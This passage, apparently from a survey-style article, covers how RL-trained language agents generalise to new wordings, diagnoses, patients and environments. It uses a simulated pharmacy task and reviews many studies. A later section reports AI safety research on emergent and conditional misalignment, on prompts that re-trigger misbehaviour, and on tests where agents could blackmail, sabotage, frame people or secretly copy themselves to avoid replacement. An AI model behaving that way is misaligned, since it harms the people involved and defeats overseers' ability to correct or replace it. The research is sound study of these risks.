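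Before moving to an unfamiliar situation, CLIN condensed the notes from its best earlier attempts into more general ones. For example, it had heated water with a stove in one room and with a lighter in another, where the stove was broken. It condensed these into a note that a heat source, such as a stove or a lighter, should be necessary to heat a substance.

With these notes, CLIN's average score rose from 48.6 to 52.7 out of 100 in what Majumder and colleagues call new environments. Only the objects and starting places changed, while the simulator and the task stayed the same, so this was not cross-environment transfer. The gain is weak evidence that the notes helped, because the standard error of the average change is nearly five points and a gain of four could easily be chance. Of the 18 tasks, nine improved and nine got worse, with changes ranging from −33 to +45 points.

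The notes helped more when the task was new and the surroundings were familiar, raising the average score by 13 points. Majumder and colleagues deliberately paired related tasks, such as boiling and freezing the same substance. Their example of a note that helped with both is "apple juice is in the fridge", which is a fact about one particular house. The pharmacy equivalent would be the father returning with a different complaint about the same baby, when the agent already knows which medicines the mother takes. We should expect a much smaller gain when the patient is also new.

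Notes can also lead an agent to repeat an old solution that doesn't work in the new case. To boil gallium, CLIN needed an oven or a blast furnace. Its notes included advice to use a stove and a caveat that an oven might be needed if the first heat source was too weak. CLIN kept retrieving the advice about the stove and failed, even though it had found the gallium and done the other steps correctly.

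### Patients from another source

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained DiagAgent, a 14B language model, to order medical examinations one at a time and then name a diagnosis. Its training patients came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. These records contain only the examinations that doctors ordered, so the researchers trained a second model, DiagGym, to generate plausible results for any others from the patient's history and true diagnosis. They then trained DiagAgent on about 15,000 patients, rewarding it for the right diagnosis and for ordering examinations that matched a reference list drawn from the patient's record.

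The test used 750 other patients from the same database and 1,507 from elsewhere: 631 from published case reports, 379 from transcribed medical reports and 497 from a synthetic dataset. In a full run, the agent ordered its own examinations. In a separate test, it received the earlier results from the reference record and only had to make the next decision.

| Test | Agent | Same database | Other sources |
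|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, full run | DiagAgent | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Right diagnosis, results supplied | DiagAgent | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 72.1% | 87.1% |
| Relevant next examination | DiagAgent | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 20.2% | 52.1% |

The outside patients were evidently easier to diagnose, because Claude 4 Sonnet, which had not practised in DiagGym, scored 8.6 points higher on them in full runs. DiagAgent's accuracy rose only slightly, so its lead over Claude fell from 11.2 points to 3.7. When the results were supplied, its lead over GPT-4o fell from 15.7 points to 5.5. Both leads shrank by about two thirds. An even better comparison would be with DiagAgent's own model before training, which diagnosed 35% of the hospital patients correctly in full runs.

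The lead in choosing the next examination shrank even more, from 48 points to 13. For the hospital patients, a choice counted as relevant if the examination appeared later in the patient's record. DiagAgent had therefore partly learned to predict what this hospital tends to order, which is less useful elsewhere. (For the outside patients, the list of relevant examinations came from the text of each case, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.)

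DiagAgent was about as persistent with outside patients as with hospital patients, averaging 6.9 and 6.7 turns respectively, while some general models stopped after two or three turns with hospital patients. Qiu and colleagues also had physicians write criteria for good diagnostic procedure in 399 of the cases. On these criteria, DiagAgent led the next-best model by seven or eight points with hospital patients, and scored 50.3% to Claude's 39.1% with outside patients. Its lead in procedure held up, even though its lead in accuracy shrank. This is consistent with DiagAgent having a general habit of investigating thoroughly, but knowledge of what to order and which diagnosis to expect that is more specific to the hospital.

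The outside patients were also more like the training patients than their origins suggest. In full runs, DiagGym, which had learned from the hospital's records, supplied their examination results too, so DiagAgent was still working largely in the hospital's environment. The researchers converted all the cases to one format, limited the examinations to conventional types and discarded cases that didn't convert well, which left 631 of 3,000 published case reports. Many of the diseases had probably appeared in training as well.

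### Simulated patients and human actors

Another way to change the source is to keep the cases and replace whoever plays the patient. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) did this for the first interview with a psychiatric patient. The researchers used RL to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 48,243 machine-written scenarios, with another language model playing the patients. They removed near-duplicates of the 127 test scenarios from the training set, so the test cases were new, although the broad types of disorder were familiar.

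On the unseen scenarios, the average score on a clinical rubric rose from 0.379 before training to 0.706 after. The judge was from the same model family as the model that set the training rewards, which may favour the trained agent. On a combined score that also included penalties for errors, the gain was 0.270 with this judge and 0.165 with GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from another company.

For 60 of the scenarios, psychiatrists played the patients. With the original automated judge, the gain from training was 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with the psychiatrists, about 60% as large. The chat interface also differed, which may account for part of the drop. Other psychiatrists then rated the transcripts without knowing which agent had produced them, and gave the trained agent the higher score in 46 of the 60 pairs. The simulation was much worse at showing which scenarios would benefit, since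 the correlation between a scenario's gain with simulated patients and its gain with psychiatrists was only 0.14.

Training used no new medical texts, and both versions of the agent had the same instructions to take a structured history, so the agent seems to have improved mainly at gathering information. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists' ratings rose by 1.21 for asking about past medical history and by 1.10 for checking physical symptoms systematically, but by only 0.61 for choosing an appropriate management plan. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that treatment plans depend more on knowledge the model already has.

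The trained agent also kept going much longer, with a median of 60 turns when psychiatrists played the patients, compared with 8 for the untrained agent. Length doesn't seem to explain all of the gains, because they weren't clearly larger in the scenarios with the most extra turns. The trained agent still left out at least one critical question in 61% of the simulated interviews, down from 97% before training.

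### From one environment to another

Much less carries over when the environment itself changes. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* also reports how agents trained in one of its five environments performed in the other four. These are the scores for the 7B model.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
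| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training in ALFWorld added 65.4 points there and 3.1 elsewhere. Across all five agents, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the others. More than half of the total gain elsewhere came from BabyAI, where every agent trained in another environment improved. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain elsewhere falls to 1.7 points. BabyAI is easier for agents trained elsewhere because it requires little background knowledge and lists the available actions at every step.

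The largest single transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose by 18.5 points. In an example from the study, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar and gets many irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searches for the key details and picks out the relevant parts of the results. This approach works in both environments because both have a search box. Training in WebShop added only two points on SearchQA, where the agent must find the answer as well as write a good query.

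Training the 7B model in BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The researchers attribute the drop to the agent coming to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. That is plausible, but TextCraft and ALFWorld don't provide such a list either, and the same agent improved slightly in both. The 3B model even improved in WebShop after training in BabyAI, from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model's drop still seems real, since adding BabyAI training to agents already trained in TextCraft or ALFWorld also lowered their WebShop scores. Hiding BabyAI's list during training and checking whether the drop disappears would test the explanation directly.

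### Which training environments do the least damage?

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an 8B Llama model and found that performance fell in almost every case. Their environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so for the main series of experiments they first fine-tuned it on example episodes from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates in per cent.

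| Then trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| ScienceWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – | −2.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. One reason for the difference from the other study may be that this model had already practised in three of the four environments and so had more skill to lose. In a second series, Liu and colleagues instead prepared the model with a short period of RL in WebShop, which raised its success there from almost zero to 34.4%. Training in ALFWorld then reduced it to 15.2%. Figures like these measure how well an agent retains a skill rather than how well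 it transfers one. More thorough practice may protect a skill better. In the five-environment study, the score of an agent fully trained in WebShop fell only from 86.5 to 86.0 there after further training in ALFWorld.

Liu and colleagues propose that training does less damage in environments where the agent has to read a lot and plan far ahead. Observations average about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and 2,900 in ScienceWorld, but only 1,600 in ALFWorld. WebShop also has long observations, but needs less planning. Realism seems to matter less. ScienceWorld resembles ALFWorld far more than Sokoban, yet agents did better in ScienceWorld after training in Sokoban than after training in ALFWorld.

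With only four environments, many other explanations would fit, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. One alternative is that an agent forgets more the more it learns, since training on ALFWorld produced both the largest gain there and the largest loss elsewhere, and ScienceWorld the smallest of each. To check this, they trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's gain in ALFWorld, while its average loss elsewhere grew only from 3.7 to 4.7 points. In the same check on ScienceWorld, however, the gain doubled and the loss elsewhere nearly doubled too, to 4.0 points. The amount learned therefore matters, but it doesn't fully explain the differences in forgetting.

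### Distracting detail and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of longer observations directly. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, and left the task unchanged. Scores in environments outside training rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The agent trained in Sokoban, for example, went from 15.0% to 24.8% in WebShop in the second series. But in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the score was still below that of the model before this training, so the extra text mainly reduced the loss that training had caused. An agent that has to ignore irrelevant text may learn to look for what matters, which would help in any environment. Familiarity might also explain some of the benefit, because one of the suggested additions to ALFWorld is a monitor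 showing a random WebShop page, which would give the agent some exposure to the test environment.

Step-by-step reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before each action, made a larger difference in some cases. In the main series, the agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Its performance in ALFWorld hardly depended on reasoning, and in the second series it was slightly better without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%). An agent that acts without reasoning can do well by linking each familiar observation to an action, much as the pharmacy network could link "knees and hips" to osteoarthritis. Such links are of little use where the observations are different. However, agents trained in WebShop or ScienceWorld did a little better in Sokoban without reasoning.

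Reasoning was either on in both training and testing or off in both, so the experiment can't show at which stage it helped. Reasoning during training may lead the agent to learn something more general, or reasoning during the test may help it work out an unfamiliar environment. Letting an agent trained without reasoning use it during the test would help to separate these two explanations.

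## Does success at one level predict success at another?

Success at one level is only weak evidence of success at another. Some agents cope with new wording but fail on new goals, while others handle new goals but can't follow an unfamiliar description of an object. The most useful studies test the same agents on both, because when the agents and environments also differ, it is hard to tell what caused a difference in results.

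### Rewording and recombining in a grid world

*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of test, set in a two-dimensional world like Minecraft. The agent reads an instruction, such as "Place a stone one block to the left of the furnace", and must gather materials and craft tools to carry it out. GPT-4 wrote about five or six wordings of each goal. One test set rewords the training goals ("Put a stone block just left of the smelter"). The other combines familiar objects in ways not seen in training, such as a furnace four blocks above a stone.

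The researchers trained four agents with RL. PPO-T combines its visual input with a ready-made numerical representation of the instruction. PPO-T+ does the same, but GPT-4 first turns the instruction into a plan. FiLM uses the instruction to adjust how the network processes the image, and Dynalang learns to predict its next visual and text inputs.

| Agent | Training goals | Reworded | New combinations | Share kept, reworded | Share kept, new combinations |
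|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 90% | 55% |
| PPO-T+ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 78% | 62% |
| FiLM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 81% | 60% |
| Dynalang | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 67% |

Rewording lowered the first three agents' scores by 4, 10 and 8 points, and new combinations lowered them by 18, 17 and 17. An agent's loss on one test therefore did not predict its loss on the other. Training scores were a better guide, since the three agents ranked in the same order in training as on new combinations, though three agents are too few to establish a rule.

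Dynalang's overall score of 0.05 on rewordings is probably a mistake, and it makes the agent appear to do worse on them than on new combinations. Dynalang scored 0.00, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.10 on the four types of task in the rewording test, which would average about 0.10 under the weights implied by the other agents' totals.

The contrast is clearest in tasks about location, such as placing a table to the left of a lake. Rewording did not lower scores on these tasks. PPO-T went from 0.33 to 0.35, PPO-T+ stayed at 0.30, and FiLM went from 0.29 to 0.30. With new combinations, all three fell to between 0.17 and 0.19, a drop that testing only wording would have missed.

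GPT-4's plans seem to have hurt PPO-T+ on reworded instructions but helped it on new goals. Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues suggest that a reworded instruction leads to a plan unlike those in training, whereas a new goal breaks down into familiar steps. If so, a single component can lower an agent's score on one test and raise it on the other.

### When a language model translates the instruction

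*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperIgor, in which a language model turns each instruction into a plan made of steps from a shared list. An RL agent receives one step at a time. The language model then learns to prefer the plans that the agent carries out well.

Agents in the same grid world trained on combined goals such as "Consume beef and create a stone pickaxe". The wording test rephrases these goals ("Devour cow meat and create a stone pickaxe"), and the other test pairs goals that never appeared together in training ("Consume beef and forge a stone blade"). SuperIgor succeeded on 21% of the training combinations, 20% of the reworded ones and 12% to 17% of the new ones. The oracle, an agent given plans written by people, fell from 43% on the training combinations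 to about 22% on the new ones.

SuperIgor's performance probably stays stable under rewording largely because of the language model. If the model translates "devour cow meat" and "consume beef" into the same step, the RL agent never encounters the new words. The wording test then mainly measures the translation and shows little about whether the agent can carry out an unfamiliar sequence of steps.

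The researchers conclude that SuperIgor generalises better than the oracle because its score drops less, but the oracle still did better on the new combinations. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the full SuperIgor system scored 0.36 on training combinations and 0.17 on new ones, so it kept 47% of its success, slightly less than the oracle's 51%.

That comparison also included a version trained only on high-reward plans. This raised success on the training combinations from 0.30 to 0.34, while success on new combinations went from 0.11 to 0.10. The one-point drop could easily be chance, but the gain on the training combinations clearly didn't carry over to new ones.

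### A household robot with the opposite weakness

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where an agent handles new combinations easily but struggles with descriptions. The agent was tested in LangR, a simulated home where it sees images and chooses actions such as picking up an apple. Four of LangR's eight tests concern wording, and the other four concern what the researchers call behavioural generalisation. Each test has 100 instructions.

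LLaRP and SemLang are earlier agents. The other three use a 3-billion-parameter model. One acts directly, one reasons before acting, and one reasons with the help of a verifier. The verifier, a second copy of the model trained on artificial mistakes, scores 16 proposed actions at each step, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

| Success rate in % | LLaRP | SemLang | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and verifier |
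|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wording* | | | | | |
| Instruction rephrased | 92 | 92 | 93 | 98 | 99 |
| Object described by context ("sports object") | 34 | 46 | 39 | 50 | 52 |
| Irrelevant text added | 32 | 66 | 72 | 85 | 92 |
| Object described by appearance | 26 | 31 | 48 | 59 | 62 |
| *Behaviour* | | | | | |
| New combination of object and instruction | 95 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Three objects to move, two in training | 47 | 80 | 68 | 64 | 82 |
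| All objects of a kind, number not given | 0 | 2 | 17 | 25 | 34 |
| Conditional instruction | 39 | 46 | 28 | 42 | 48 |

Every agent succeeded on at least 95% of the new combinations, but none exceeded 62% when the instruction described an object by its appearance. Success with new goals therefore doesn't guarantee success with new words. (Identifying a "yellow curved fruit" does take more than vocabulary, as it did for the robot looking for an orange object.)

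The new combinations were probably easier in LangR than in CrafText because LangR's simulator handles the movements, so fetching a lemon instead of an apple changes one word of the action. In CrafText, the agent has to carry out every step itself, and a new combination may require different materials and a different route.

The scores also vary widely within each group. The agent with a verifier got 99% on rephrased instructions and 52% on objects described by context, although both test wording. It is therefore hard to predict how difficult a test is just from whether it concerns wording or behaviour.

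### How well these tests match the pharmacy levels

All the rewordings match wording generalisation fairly well, although they change the instruction rather than a patient's replies. New combinations are harder to classify. A new pair of objects resembles subtask generalisation if "put one object next to another" counts as a case, because the case is known but the correct outcome is new, whereas it is task generalisation if every goal counts as its own case. LangR's conditional instructions are closer to task generalisation because they require a kind of reasoning that training didn't include.

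Subtask generalisation is a poor match in one important respect. The instructions in CrafText and LangR tell the agent what has changed, while a new diagnosis is hidden at first. An agent could do well on every test in both and still overlook gout, because none of the tests requires it to discover that its usual answer is wrong.

### When the levels should agree

Two scores can rise and fall together without measuring the same skill. Let b be an agent's success on its training goals, r the share of that success it keeps after rewording, and q the share it keeps on new goals. Its test scores are then

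S_reworded = b × r and S_new = b × q

If agents differ mainly in b, the stronger ones will do better on both tests, even if r and q are unrelated. Results on LangR roughly fit this pattern. For the five agents, from LLaRP to the one with a verifier, average scores are 46, 59, 63, 73 and 76 on the four wording tests and 45, 56, 53, 57 and 65 on the four behaviour tests. The correlation is about 0.9, but three of the five agents share a base model, so they are hardly independent.

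In CrafText, b varies only from 0.40 to 0.45 if we leave out Dynalang. Among the remaining agents, PPO-T has the highest r and the lowest q, and PPO-T+ has the lowest r and the highest q. A wording test can therefore help to tell a good agent from a bad one but be useless for choosing between two good ones. Rankings similarly changed in ALFWorld-Para, where an RL algorithm's lead on familiar instructions could disappear after rewording.

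The best reason to expect scores at different levels to agree is that a single weakness can limit them all. Choosing the wrong action is one such weakness. The verifier in LangR targets it and improved seven of the eight results; the eighth was already at 97%. A verifier without the special training didn't help, so the improvement came from better judgement, not just from considering more actions.

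In the pharmacy, asking too few questions could be such a weakness. An agent that does this will miss both new diagnoses and the causes of illness in new patients, so teaching it to ask more should help with both. The problem might not show in its wording score, because the agent can succeed with a shortcut when the diagnoses are familiar.

Failure on new wording better predicts failure on new cases when those cases also come in new words. An agent that can't understand a patient's unfamiliar phrasing will probably fail with a new patient too, because that patient also uses unfamiliar phrasing. The LangR agents didn't have this problem on new combinations because the instructions still used the objects' ordinary names.

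### Models that only look repaired

Developers face the same question when they test safety, because they can check a model in only a limited number of situations before releasing it into many others. Safety tests measure a model's tendency to behave well rather than an ability, and many are single questions in a chat.

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies and found that the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

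One remedy is to mix the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% for a model trained on data with only 20% insecure code.

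The effect was much smaller when the helpful conversations came afterwards. With 10,000 of them, the rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format. The model also matters. In another experiment, the training prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching. When the test questions mentioned teaching materials, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 7.1% of its answers and GPT-4o in only 0.3%. Without that mention, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in almost none.

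A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. When tested with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", they gave that name at substantial rates, although the results varied a lot between training runs. The models apparently responded more to the words the two instructions shared than to their opposite meanings.

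These are changes at the wording level, because only the text around the question changes. Familiar wording is normally the easy part of a test, but here it triggers the behaviour the test is supposed to find. Random paraphrases would be unlikely to include a request for a Python string, so a tester needs to know what the bad training data looked like.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a way to predict where such misbehaviour will appear. Before training a model on harmful prompts, they ran it on those prompts and averaged its internal activity. They then measured how far its internal activity on each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After the harmful training, another language model rated the trained model's answers to these 822 prompts for evilness from 0 to 100.

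The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect reverse order. Before the harmful training, it was −0.07. The −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network with the best result. The pattern appeared in many layers, though.

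When Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions, distance did not predict the effect of the rewording, with correlations of −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07 for three models. Small changes to a prompt can still have large effects. Adding random fragments of text to the end of a question produced average spreads of 52 to 74 points in evilness. A direction in the model's internal activity, fitted to its behaviour on the 822 prompts, predicted the effect of paraphrases somewhat better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42.

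The distance between two situations may help predict whether bad behaviour spreads from one to the other, but it can't replace testing different wordings. The form of the training data matters too. When researchers presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average.

### From questionnaires to agents

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers don't establish how an agent built on that model would act. In the paper's example, the questionnaire tells the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might learn of its replacement from one email among chat messages and company documents. To copy itself, it would have to think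 of doing so without being offered the option, and then do it over many steps.

Relying on a questionnaire therefore requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that the model's answers match its behaviour inside a scaffold, or harness. The second, situation-generalisation, is that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. In the terms used for the pharmacy, moving from a questionnaire to an agent is cross-environment transfer, because the observations and the available actions both change. Skills carried over poorly between text environments, which is a reason to doubt that good behaviour carries over automatically.

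Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They also point out that models often change their answers when a description is reworded without changing its meaning. If the answers are predictions of what the model would do, some must be wrong. A questionnaire whose answers change with the wording is a poor basis for conclusions about wider generalisation.

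Some of the evidence is less relevant because it concerns ability rather than safety. For instance, a scaffold that helps a model solve more puzzles changes what it can do, but this doesn't show that questionnaires rank models wrongly on safety. A questionnaire might fail to predict any particular action and still identify the safer of two models. Ranking many models by their questionnaire answers and by their actions, then comparing the rankings, would settle this better than the present evidence, which is presented as preliminary.

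### Training close to the test, or far from it

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets that differed in how closely they resembled a safety test, and compared the results. The test puts an agent in fictional scenarios where it can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

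| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model also giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

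Training on scenarios similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice to users facing dilemmas did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, although its dataset was much smaller and much less like the test, in which the agent itself has to act.

Both models scored 1%, but the score is better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere for the model trained on advice. That model had to transfer what it learned from chat to acting as an agent that uses tools, while the other was tested on scenarios similar to those it was trained on.

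The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, so distance alone doesn't explain the result. Claude had rewritten the advice to follow Anthropic's published principles for the model more closely. Without that final rewriting, the rate was 19%, even though the data was just as far from the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations substantially reduced misalignment in the agent tests, although the tools couldn't help with the user's request. The model may have learned that the same principles apply when tools are present.

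OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a case where the effect faded with distance. During midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and later training, the researchers gave one model stories about AI systems that behave well, another stories about systems that behave badly, and a third neither. They then trained all three on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, without safety training.

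On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples first. In chat tests, the two story-trained models mostly scored about the same, and on one test the model trained on bad examples behaved better. In the agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement in their agent tests from 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI. The models, the stories and the tests all differed, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found that transfer was inconsistent for behaviours that the training couldn't demonstrate, and that small amounts of conflicting data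 later in training could override what the model had learned. Most of that evidence comes from one simple setting, usually with a single training run per condition.

More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that training on simple one-turn conversations can improve behaviour in complex agent tasks if it follows midtraining on the model spec, a description of how the model should behave. In *SIGMA* (2026), training on one-turn dilemmas also made agents safer over many steps. However, when the reward came only from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the answers, the results were mixed. Training reduced harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but was ineffective on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether they choose harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals.

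## How is a separate test built for each level?

Each level needs its own test, because a score at one level is weak evidence about the others. PharmaSimText has enough material for all three tests, with seven cases, 37 case-diagnosis pairs, and ten wordings of each pair. The tests differ in what the tester keeps out of training.

| Level | Kept out of training in one run | Test variants per run | Runs needed to test everything once |
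|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | One wording of every pair | 37 | 10 |
| Subtask | One diagnosis of every case | Up to 70 | 8 |
| Task | One whole case | 40 to 80 | 7 |

These numbers assume one agent trained on all the patients. The subtask test takes eight runs because the gynaecological case has eight diagnoses; cases with fewer diagnoses need fewer runs. Rotating the held-out material takes more computing but is worth it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that testing on a single context tends to produce a method that suits that context and little else.

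### New wordings

The simplest split holds out some wordings of each diagnosis at random, as Radmehr and colleagues did. This can leak test sentences into training, because different diagnoses often share a reply. For example, patients with osteoarthritis and bursitis might describe their exercise with the same ten phrasings. If the tester holds out phrasing 7 for osteoarthritis but not for bursitis, the agent will have already seen the test sentence in training. With a separate 80/10/10 split for each diagnosis, this happens 80% of the time for a reply that two diagnoses share, and almost always for one that all five joint-pain diagnoses share. The leak makes the test easier but not worthless, because replies that belong to only one diagnosis aren't affected. Holding out the same phrasing numbers for every diagnosis of a case prevents it.

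The phrasings also need to differ more than GPT-4's near-duplicates do. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write many rewordings of instructions for robots. They measured the distance between numerical representations of the sentences and built each set by repeatedly adding the candidate furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set, a method that rarely selects near-duplicates.

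It also helps to label each rewording by type and score each type separately. For OpenVLA, one of the robot policies that Li and colleagues tested, replacing words lowered success by 14.8 points, adding typos and odd capitals lowered it by 28.8, and restructuring sentences lowered it by 48. The household agents in ALFWorld-Para had most trouble with synonyms for objects, which Li and colleagues deliberately avoided in their rewordings. A patient's reply could vary in its symptom words, sentence structure, spelling and length. Keeping one of these types out of training entirely would make the test a systematic shift.

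More varied rewordings are more likely to change the meaning, and language models don't reliably detect when this happens. One researcher in the robot study read 240 rewordings that a language model had approved and judged that 78 changed the task. Leaving those out hardly affected the results, but the researchers could only know that after checking. For Kim and colleagues' ALFWorld-Para, three people judged a sample of rewordings independently, before any agent had been run and without knowing which verdict would favour the benchmark. All the errors they found came from substituted words, such as "saucepan" for "pot".

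For the pharmacy, a more specific check would be to show the reviewer a reworded reply beside all the original replies to that question and ask which one it matches. The father's remark that the stools are a normal colour is part of the evidence against a viral infection. A rewording that omits the colour might pass as a fair paraphrase, but it removes evidence the agent needs.

Li and colleagues also used their wording test to find out whether training on varied phrasings helps. They trained one copy of OpenVLA further on 210 phrasings of its ten tasks, and a control copy for the same amount on the original instructions only. Rewording the instructions in ways neither copy had seen lowered the control's score by 26.4 points and did not measurably lower the other copy's. The pharmacy network had trained on eight phrasings of every reply, which makes its 99% on a ninth or tenth less surprising.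 Training it on one phrasing, then two, then four would show how much of that score depends on the variety.

### New diagnoses

For a subtask test, the tester removes all ten variants of one diagnosis, such as gout, from the joint-pain case, trains the agent on the rest, and tests it on gout alongside the familiar diagnoses.

Before training, it is worth checking that the replies make it possible to tell the diagnoses apart. If gout and bursitis patients gave identical replies to every question, no agent could distinguish them. The seven cases contain 85 pairs of diagnoses that an agent might have to distinguish. GPT-4 wrote the replies as a table with a column per illness and a row per question, so a short script can confirm that the two illnesses in each pair have different replies to at least one question.

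If the gout patients use only phrasings held out from training, the agent might fail because of the wording rather than the new diagnosis. If they use the training phrasings, the agent has already seen the replies that gout shares with other diagnoses, and only the replies specific to gout are new. Testing both kinds of phrasing and reporting the results separately shows whether a new diagnosis is harder when the wording is also new.

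The tester also has to decide whether to keep gout on the list of answers during training. If it stays, the penalty teaches the agent to avoid it, and gout resembles a rare disease that was always possible but never came up. Adding gout only for the test is more like adding a new disease to the curriculum. Both situations are realistic, and running both tests would show how much of the failure comes from the penalty.

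When gout is added for the test, it has to be on the list for every joint-pain patient, because listing it only when it is correct would give the answer away. The length of the list should also vary during training, for instance by leaving out a random wrong cause in each episode. Otherwise the test list would be longer than any in training, and an LLM agent with notes might notice the extra option and choose it for that reason.

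### New patients

Testing task generalisation requires training a single agent on several patients, which the original design did not do. The agent trains on six patients and is then tested on the seventh without further training.

One difficulty is choosing which version of the agent to test. If the validation set contains new wordings of the training patients, it favours versions that have memorised those patients. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar kinds of data, uses validation data that differs from the training data in a similar way to the test data. For its wildlife photographs, the training, validation and test pictures all come from different cameras. The equivalent in the pharmacy is to train on five patients, choose the version that does best on a sixth, and test it on the seventh.

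A subtask test would likewise need a second held-out diagnosis for validation. That would leave only two diagnoses for training in the baby's case, so it is probably better to make validation choices on the other cases.

An LLM agent's notes have to follow the same split. In a task test, the agent should receive only notes on other patients. In a subtask test, it can receive notes on the same patient, but the program must select them without using the correct diagnosis.

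### When a new patient has an old diagnosis

Holding out a whole case doesn't guarantee that its diagnoses are new. For example, the diagnoses in the urological case, about a 56-year-old man, overlap heavily with those in the gynaecological one.

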